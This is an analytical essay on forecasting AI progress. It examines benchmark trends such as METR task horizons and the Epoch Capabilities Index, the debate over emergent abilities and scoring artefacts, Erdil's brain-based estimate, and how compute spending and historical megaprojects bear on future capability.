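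GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023 and o1 about 142 in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The index rose by nine to ten points a year over the first period and about 14 a year over the second. Its growth sped up once, around 2024, and has been fairly steady since. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian site iXBT.

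In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (21 November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a way to convert these points into task lengths. He reports that among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a gain of about five points on the index. The earlier rate then implies a doubling time of a little over six months, and the later rate implies about 130 days. These closely match two of METR's three figures. The agreement isn't independent evidence, since the conversion is based on the models METR tested, but it gives some reason to prefer 131 days to 89 when extending the trend. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based the estimate on Anthropic's version of the index, and it fits the 37 hours that a doubling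 time of 131 days gives for November 2026.

Anthropic's models have improved less steadily. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company and reported on 5 November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thinks AI's help with research caused most of the acceleration. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if we include models Anthropic hasn't released. The public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

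Naam suggests Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would raise its rate of progress without raising the whole field's. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but other kinds of spending could have contributed. If METR is right about the role of AI, a line fitted to the public record up to 2025 will underestimate future capabilities.

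### Does the trend hold for real work?

Naam mainly argues that none of these charts shows what AI does in practice. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' success rates on its own researchers' tasks, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* Naam read the results as essentially flat. After OpenAI's update in November, he estimated that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, compared with about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert the Epoch index into METR horizons are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. People who know a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but that still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

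The November data seem to show improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. However, Naam says the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

A rough version of METR's calculation shows how both can be right. We treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is between METR's two slower estimates. But the 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve became flatter because the agents got much better at long tasks without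 becoming much more reliable on short ones.

This calculation extrapolates far from two data points, especially for the 80% figures, which are far below the two-hour minimum. If the pattern is real, it undermines METR's expectation that horizons at higher success rates follow the same trend, at least outside its test tasks. The tasks agents can complete reliably would then fall further and further behind those they can complete only some of the time.

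METR's newer tests also show models improving but still performing poorly. In one test, models design a new AI evaluation, a task that has no automatic check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of these evaluations useful, but rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" for those of a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain hard to establish trends on such tasks.

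OpenAI's figures have another weakness as a trend, because nobody holds the tasks constant. iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The success rates would understate progress if the researchers delegated harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suit an agent and kept the others for themselves.

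## Can an ability appear that earlier models showed no sign of?

We can extend a trend only once scores have begun to change. METR's chart and the Epoch index track tasks that models already complete some of the time, but sceptics often point to tasks on which every model has scored zero. Those scores are compatible with either no progress or steady progress too small for the test to detect.

### Steady loss, sudden abilities

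*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a language model's particular abilities can appear abruptly, even though its loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token, falls smoothly as developers add training compute, data and parameters. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The figure was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

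*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper's examples include ways of using a model as well as tasks. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps, for example, improved its answers to math problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. The threshold also varies between models. Arithmetic scores began rising sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations of training compute for GPT-3, but at about 10<sup>23</sup> for Google's LaMDA.

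One case on the list is a warning about predicting a model's limits from how it works. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that it might have failed because it processes text only from left to right, and they proposed training a model of similar size that works in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and beat chance, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute. The developers' explanation was sensible, but it would have been wrong to treat it as a limit on left-to-right models.

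Wei and colleagues call the tasks that models can't yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". We can't estimate from their list of emergent abilities how likely models are to learn these tasks, because the list includes only tasks on which scores rose. On dozens of others in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, even the largest models of 2022 still scored no better than chance.

### How a score can create a jump

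If the answer to a problem is ten tokens long and the tester accepts only a perfect answer, LeCun's formula for accumulating errors gives the chance of passing as p<sup>10</sup>, where p is the accuracy per token.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 3% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | almost none |
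| 95% | 60% | almost none |

From the top row to the bottom one, accuracy per token less than doubles, but success on whole answers rises about 600-fold. On a chart of whole answers, the ability seems to appear suddenly. The last column shows that short tests can also miss rare successes. A model that gets 60% of its tokens right will more often than not score zero on a test of 100 questions.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this formula to argue that many of the reported jumps come from the choice of score. They gave multiplication and addition problems to four sizes of GPT-3 and scored the same answers in two ways. As model size increased, the share of perfect answers jumped, while the number of tokens someone would have to change to correct an answer fell smoothly. When they added many more test questions, even the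 smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance.

Multiple-choice tests produce jumps differently. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit if it gives the right answer a probability of 49%, but full credit at 51%. If the probability passes 50% on many questions at about the same model size, the score jumps. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, would only fall from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues took BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA had improved suddenly, rescored them with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared.

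They also report that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appear under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because its strength depends on how many of all the tasks use those two scores. The re-marked LaMDA tests are better evidence, since only the marking changed. So is their demonstration that anyone can create a jump on purpose. They trained networks to recognise handwritten characters and gave credit only when a network got every character in a group right, which made a smooth improvement look sudden.

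This is uncomfortable for sceptics, because the small GPT-3 models' near-zero arithmetic scores looked like a complete inability to add but were partly a product of strict marking. Wei and colleagues had already noticed something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where small models assigned more probability to the correct answers as they got larger, while their scores stayed near chance. But a rising probability doesn't guarantee success. If accuracy per token climbs to 70% and stops there, the model will get no more than 3% of ten-token answers right.

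### Jumps that remain

Jason Wei has defended the earlier reports by arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* An answer of 376 to 100 + 278 is closer than −9.34, and giving partial credit is useful for forecasting, but neither answer helps somebody who needs the sum. Likewise, a computer program either breaks into a server or doesn't. People experience a sudden change even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

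Changing the scoring method doesn't always smooth the curve. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain when the answer takes a single step or the score is continuous. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) still found abrupt improvement on two popular multiple-choice tests when it scored models by the probability of the correct answer. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when.

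Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that we can perhaps stop worrying about larger models being unpredictable. His paper is more careful: it claims that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, but explicitly doesn't claim that language models can't have any. A smooth curve underneath the jump is also reassuring only if somebody finds and measures it in time.

Some abruptness seems to come from luck in training. Before training a network, developers set its parameters to random numbers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, on many tasks, models of the same size either solve the task reliably or fail completely, depending on those starting numbers. Larger models succeed more often. The paper then followed small models, with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten random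 starts at each size, and found that an ability appears suddenly when the network learns which earlier tokens to attend to.

If the same holds for large models, the average score over many training runs could improve smoothly even though whether any single run produces the ability depends largely on chance. A developer that trains its largest model only once sees only one of the possible outcomes. If that model scores zero, the result is weak evidence about other models of the same size, and even weaker evidence about larger ones.

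### Seeing an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear using only models that didn't have it. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of the task, lets it beat chance at a smaller size, and more examples lower that size further. The researchers fine-tuned weak models with different numbers of examples, noted the size at which the ability appeared each time, and used the pattern to estimate the size at which it would appear with only the few examples that fit in a prompt.

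They measured a model's strength by its loss L, and assumed that its score is

A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the score from guessing. The score stays there until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises at a rate set by A. With D fine-tuning examples, they took the point of emergence to be

E(D) = k(log D)<sup>α</sup> + C,

and fitted k, α and C to the results. The fit used partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. They kept back models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to check the forecasts.

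All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true point. (A nat is a unit of loss, and a fall of 0.1 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about a tenth more probability.) The researchers then removed the stronger weak models to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it gave usable forecasts from models with about a quarter of the training compute needed for the ability to appear. On tests of common sense and grammar, it needed models with about half. One GSM8K forecast was off by more than 0.1 nats, even though a forecast from models with less compute had been within that limit.

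The limit also allows fairly large errors. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would need about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, to begin solving APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter version solved 0.16% of them, and there was no larger LLaMA 2 to check the prediction against. The predicted point was 0.15 nats beyond the existing model, so 0.15 nats at that scale corresponds to nearly a fivefold increase in size, and an error of 0.1 nats could mean misjudging the required size by a factor of two or three.

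Forecasting a score is much easier once it has risen above the minimum. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead in training compute with the thousandfold lead of OpenAI's forecasts, which covered tasks that its models could already partly do. If training compute grew fourfold every year, a fourfold lead would give one year's warning and a thousandfold lead about five.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compares 77 published models from 21 families without training any new ones. Alexander cited the single factor from this study against Pinker. The study reduces the models' scores on standard tests to three numbers, which together account for about 97% of the differences. Within a family, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. The study then fits an S-curve relating the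 three numbers to success on a harder task.

They fitted the curves to the 47 weaker models and tested them on the 30 stronger ones. The cutoff was the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the largest Llama 2 used ten times as much. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both from Wei's list of emergent abilities. With many models plotted, the supposed jumps were steep but smooth curves, and the fit often predicted where the steep part would be from models that scored only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from training compute alone had much larger errors. The group also published its curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. It reports that the forecasts held up, even for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

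This is impressive, but Ruan and colleagues predicted how GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on ordinary tests, which nobody has until the model exists. Forecasting an unbuilt model's performance means forecasting those scores too, and the errors add up. The researchers also tested their agent predictions on few models, holding out GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

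Later work has made such fits look less dependable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores vary with loss and found a close fit to the expected straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that scores on some tasks get worse as models grow, while scores on others get worse and then recover, so a forecast based only on the decline would get the direction of the recovery wrong.

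Average performance is easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks, between test scores and the number of bits a model needs to encode a character of text. That supports Ganguli's comparison with the weather, but we can't use it to predict when a particular ability will arrive. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the best score that models trained with a given amount of compute can reach after further training, because further training can change scores a great deal even when the original compute stays the same.

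The most precise recent forecasts come from looking inside the network. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random start, to predict when each would learn induction. Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text (after "Ada Lovelace", a second "Ada" makes "Lovelace" likely). It depends on a simpler component that looks up the preceding token. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The component typically formed before induction by about 15% of the training run.

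Howe also tried to make his own method fail. He built a language in which looking up the preceding token is useful in itself, and trained ten models that were unable to learn induction. The simple warning sign appeared in all ten. A stricter sign, which combined several parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. The method therefore requires someone to know beforehand which components make up an ability. Researchers know this for induction, but not for designing a drug or running a company. The warning also comes during training, which is too late for anyone planning years ahead.

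### Erdil's two methods of forecasting

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, proposes a different way to predict progress on tasks that no model can do. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. For the rest, he would reason from first principles, considering factors such as how much computation the brain uses, how much training data is available for a task, and how hard it is to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

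He gives remote office work and robotics as areas where extending today's low scores in a straight line might put success decades or centuries away. Suppose a score rises from 1% to 2% in a year. If it keeps rising by one point a year, it will reach 98% after another 96 years. If the odds of success instead keep multiplying by the same factor each year, as they do on the S-curves that METR and Epoch use, it will take 11 years. But on a test of 100 questions, the difference between 1% and 2% is a single question, so neither forecast is very reliable.

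Erdil supports his case with forecasts that went wrong. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning soon made this false. In the 2010s, when the most successful systems classified and predicted, a popular economics book described AI as "prediction machines". Programs that write and draw followed. Erdil thinks people who now talk about "generative AI" are making the same mistake by picturing future systems as cheaper and better chatbots.

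He also reproduces a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in Harvard Business Review in 2016. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. Ng was describing the systems of the time rather than forecasting, so the table shows how little a reader could have learned about AI in 2025 from a correct description of AI in 2016.

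Frey and Osborne were also partly right, though apparently for the wrong reason. They expected computers to do best where people can measure success, and models have improved fastest on tasks with checkable answers. Erdil argues that this happened because measurable success makes it easier to train a model by trial and error.

His main target is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. The calculation begins with tasks that make up about 20% of US wages, which earlier research had judged to be exposed to language models. Acemoglu assumes that automation will pay for itself on 23% of those, a share taken from research on computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. He puts the saving in labour costs at around 30%, and labour is about half of the total cost, so total costs fall by 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives 0.7%. (Erdil converts the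 15% saving into a 17.6% gain in productivity and gets 0.8%.)

Erdil thinks this is reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but not for whatever AI exists in ten years. The objection is fair, because the two shares at the start of the calculation describe present technology and largely determine the result. If ten years of progress doubled both, the gain would be about 2.8%. Acemoglu's method still has merit, because readers can check each input and replace the ones they doubt. Also, an ability that first appears in year eight won't add much to output by year ten if firms are slow to adopt it.

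The failed extrapolations don't show that reasoning from first principles does better. Erdil's best-known example of such reasoning is Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 estimated the brain's computing power at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. As an example of extrapolation, Erdil cites Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked experts how far AI had come in 20 years and extrapolated that human-level AI would take a century or more. Neither predicted date has arrived yet.

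### From the brain to a 10% chance by 2030

Erdil starts from the fact that brains exist. If a neural network had everything a brain has, it should be able to do any cognitive task that a brain can. He lists four requirements:

- enough computing power to run it, about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second;
- enough training compute, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, since a person lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds by the age of 30;
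- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime;
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

Erdil thinks developers can already meet the first three for most tasks, so they lack only the algorithm. The genome limits its size to less than 100 megabytes. Evolution found it, and thermodynamics limits the useful computation that evolution could have done to about 10<sup>45</sup> operations. Developers have used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup>. Erdil assumes that the amount needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between what they have used and 10<sup>45</sup>. If they start from 10<sup>30</sup>, 15 factors of ten remain. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which would cover three of the 15 and give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this in case the reasoning is wrong, which leaves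 a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

Most of the uncertainty comes from assuming an even spread, which Erdil calls a conservative solution to the lack of better information. Other spreads that are about as defensible give quite different answers.

| Assumption | Chance by 2030 | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's: start at 10<sup>30</sup>, all factors of ten equally likely | 20% | 10% |
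| Start at 10<sup>26</sup> instead | 16% | 8% |
| Compute grows 100-fold, not 1,000-fold | 13% | 7% |
| Likelihood rises steadily from zero at the start of the range | 4% | 2% |
| Likelihood falls steadily to zero at the end of the range | 36% | 18% |

Evolution searched blindly, while researchers can reason about what to try, which favours the bottom row. But developers spend much of their compute on training networks by methods they already have, and probably not all of this counts as searching for a new one. The upper limit is also uncertain. Anyone doing this calculation must come from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so we can't rule out that evolution was very lucky here and that a typical search would take more than 10<sup>45</sup> operations.

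The data requirement is also disputable. A person's lifetime of data includes the results of their own actions, which researchers such as LeCun and Sutton think today's systems lack. However, the conditions on Erdil's list are sufficient rather than necessary, and developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute than any brain uses. He expects the first human-level systems to work this way, and says that accounting for it should raise the figure well above 10%, though he doesn't know by how much.

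More strangely, the calculation ignores partial success. Suppose developers have used up one of the three factors of ten since March 2025 without finding the algorithm. Two of the remaining 14 then fall before the end of the decade, so the chance drops from 20% to 14%, or 7% after halving. It drops by the same amount whether models did not improve or, as on ARC-AGI-3, went from half a percent to more than 60%. The estimate is a reason not to put the chance near zero, but judging whether human-level AI is getting closer requires other evidence.

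Erdil also uses the comparison with brains to guess which abilities will come first. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but very little time to refine scientific reasoning, so people should be easier to beat at science than at folding laundry. Researchers who judged jobs by what language models could do in 2023 had instead concluded that a need for scientific skills protects a task from automation. Models' rapid progress in mathematics fits Erdil's prediction, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that mathematical answers are easy to check. A better test would be scientific work with no answer key, such as choosing which experiment to run.

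## What do funding and the developers' intent add?

Erdil's estimate assumes that developers will multiply their compute a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which someone has to fund. Money is evidence about future capability because it buys most of what produces capability: chips, buildings, electricity, training data, and researchers who find better methods. Budgets also become public a year or two before the models they fund. But developers can fail to turn money into compute, or compute into capability.

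### From money to capability

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

Most AI chips probably aren't used for the leading language models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The share was probably still under half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. Other chips are used to select advertisements or run smaller companies' models.

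The developers' resources are a better guide. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chips also improved, so OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

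*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs, which produce the models customers use, and the rest for experiments. It also cites data showing that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though developers have disclosed little since 2024.

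For the step from compute to capability, Cunningham and colleagues use a simple scaling law. Across the models in Epoch's data, the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, T:

gain in points = 6.5 × ln(T<sub>2</sub>/T<sub>1</sub>).

A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 15 points, which is about the gap between GPT-4 and o1. Each further 15 points requires another tenfold increase, as in Altman's logarithmic formula.

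Better methods have the same effect as more compute. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds every year, which is equivalent to tripling the compute. If training compute also quadruples each year, the combined growth is twelvefold, and the index should rise by 6.5 × ln 12, or about 16 points a year. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the formula fits recent progress fairly well. The formula may overstate the effect of compute, because larger models also tend to be newer and to use better methods.

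So spending predicts steady progress only while budgets keep multiplying. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a constant budget buys only 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. Methods might also improve more slowly, since researchers need chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, assumes that growth in the time horizon changes in proportion to growth in compute. If horizons double every 131 days while compute quadruples each year, they would double every 262 days once compute only doubles each year. The last column below applies the same proportion to the index.

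| Yearly growth in training compute | Points a year if methods still improve threefold | Points a year if all progress slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 16 | 16 |
| 2 times | 12 | 8 |
| 1.3 times (constant budget) | 9 | 3 |

The gap between the columns is large, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Whitfill and his co-authors applied their formula to OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030 and found that slower growth in compute delays milestones, with the longest delays for long tasks and high success rates.

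### What could stop budgets from multiplying?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would probably be possible by 2030. That would be as big a step up from 2024's models as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Epoch expected electric power to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. A year later, its *AI in 2030* estimated that if trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would need a thousand times the compute of the largest in 2025, and investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

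Larger sites take longer to build. xAI built a data centre with over 100,000 chips in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical at that size, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Meta's planned Hyperion site, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. The credit rating agency Moody's reports that customers have already booked almost all the AI memory chips due in 2027 and 2028. It also reports that a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe (Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* summarises its outlook). Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

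Physical shortages have already reduced spending a little. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered data centre capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Predicting when data will run short is harder. In 2025, Epoch thought developers could get around a shortage with machine-generated data and with images, sound and video. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more pessimistic argument that most apparent progress in methods is really progress in data. If so, fields where good data is expensive will fall behind no matter how many chips developers buy.

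Money may run short before any of these things. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle had $556.9 billion in capital spending and generated $542.9 billion from operations. Their capital spending exceeded the money from operations for the first time since 2011, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. Moody's thinks most of the big cloud companies can carry more debt, but warns that rising borrowing costs could eventually hold back their spending.

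Investors are getting nervous too. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its third-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. In a November survey of fund managers by Bank of America, 52% expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports this alongside its own survey of technology executives at 180 large American companies, none of whom planned to cut their AI budgets. But those executives answered between May and July, before the worst of the doubts. And if one big spender did make a cut, total spending wouldn't necessarily fall.

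OpenAI and Anthropic could also keep growing for a while without an increase in total spending, by taking over chips that others use now. In Epoch's example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Within five years they have about 80%. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring that spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch considers growth like this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy by then. It doesn't predict a sudden stop, because companies would still have their existing chips, could buy better ones, and could keep improving their methods.

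### Toby Ord's case for an earlier slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow sooner. In essays listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he argues that most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using much more compute every time a model answers, and that reinforcement learning scales much worse than the original training on text. He adds that the cost of having an agent do a task may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks agents can do.

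In February 2026 Ord thought developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the compute for training on text, and perhaps tenfold again before the total budget limited further increases. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* he therefore predicts only slight slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He also thinks benchmarks hide part of the problem, because they mostly test the skills that reinforcement learning improves.

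One commenter replied with an argument from OpenAI that the value of the models rises exponentially along with their cost. If a two-hour task is worth exactly twice as much as a one-hour task, a company that pays more than twice as much each time it doubles the length of task its models can do will eventually lose money. The commenter thought it too simple to assume that value is proportional to length, and that seems right. A system that can finish a whole project may be worth much more than one that does it in pieces, because somebody then has to check the pieces and put them together.

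The scaling law suggests that value would have to rise only slightly faster than task length to keep up with training compute. On Naam's figures, doubling the length of task a model can do corresponds to a gain of five points on the index, which takes 2.2 times the training compute, before allowing for better methods and cheaper chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose much faster than this would require in early 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, according to Epoch. But the 2.2 figure covers only training, and Ord's argument about the cost of running agents still stands. Ord expected little slowdown in 2026, so the lack of one in the index through September doesn't count against him.

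### What large budgets bought in the past

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a government buying a breakthrough. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses it to argue that brilliant minds aren't enough. Only 4% of the project's almost $2 billion cost went to the scientists' laboratory at Los Alamos, while 80% went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. But money could solve the production problem because the physics was largely known. Enrico Fermi's group had a small reactor running in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test.

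Apollo was similar. When John F. Kennedy announced the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, in 1961, engineers already understood the mechanics of the flight, and rockets had carried people into space. NASA spent about $25 billion, tested the equipment in a series of flights, and landed two men in July 1969.

Samuel Langley had more money than his rivals but failed to build a full-sized aircraft that could fly. The American government gave him $50,000 for the project, and his engine was four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His small unmanned models had flown well, but in 1903 the full-sized machine fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, so they could learn from a bad design without building an aircraft.

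Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and cost roughly $400 million over ten years, set out to build computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. The engineers built fast logic machines, but not ones that understood language as they had hoped, because nobody knew how to write that understanding down as logical rules.

Fusion power has had public funding since the 1950s and still doesn't supply electricity. Physicists understand the reaction, but keeping the fuel hot and confined for long enough is very hard, and a large experimental reactor can take decades to build. The partners in the international reactor ITER planned to start it in 2016 and now plan to begin research in 2034. But governments spent much less on fusion than early plans called for, so it is an imperfect test of what funding can do.

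| Programme | Was the basic science known? | How fast was feedback? | Was there a working small version? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Largely | Fast for most components | Yes, a reactor | Bomb in 1945 |
| Apollo | Yes | Months between test flights | Yes, flights in Earth orbit | Landing in 1969 |
| Langley's aircraft | Only in part | Very few full-sized trials | Yes, unmanned models | Crashed in 1903 |
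| Fifth Generation | Not for language | Fast for hardware, slow for understanding | Only for narrow tasks | Machines built, main goal missed |
| Fusion power | Yes for the reaction, less so for confinement | Years to decades | Yes, brief reactions | No power plant yet |
| AGI | No | Fast in code and math, often slow elsewhere | Yes, today's models | Not yet known |

We can't use five well-known cases to estimate how often large programmes succeed. The cases suggest that a working small version isn't enough, since Langley had one and still failed. In the two clear successes, the teams also understood the science well and could test their components quickly.

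Unlike Langley, AI developers have a measured relation between size and performance that has held over many orders of magnitude. Like the builders of the uranium plants, they can calculate roughly what a larger facility will produce. But they can only calculate a score on an index. Nobody has a theory of what general intelligence requires, so developers could hit every target on the index and still miss something, as the Fifth Generation engineers did.

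Mukunda expects the value of AI to depend on feedback. He contrasts coding and math with curing cancer, which requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. He also thinks returns will diminish, and cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The chip industry is a good comparison, but it supports both sides. Each doubling became more expensive, but the doublings continued for decades because the industry could afford them.

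### What developers' aims add to their budgets

Companies can buy chips without trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in the third-quarter results of Amazon and Google. Both companies instead talk to investors about demand for cloud computing. The AI developers are much more explicit about their aims. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, for example, sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

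Such aims matter because developers react to their systems' failures. An engineer who reads that models can't count letters or solve a certain kind of puzzle can collect examples, write a test and train the next model on it. A list of present shortcomings is therefore partly a list of things people are working on. AI differs in this way from an earthquake fault, which doesn't change because somebody has described it. The first shortcomings to go will probably be well-known ones that are easy to test for and that customers would pay to get rid of.

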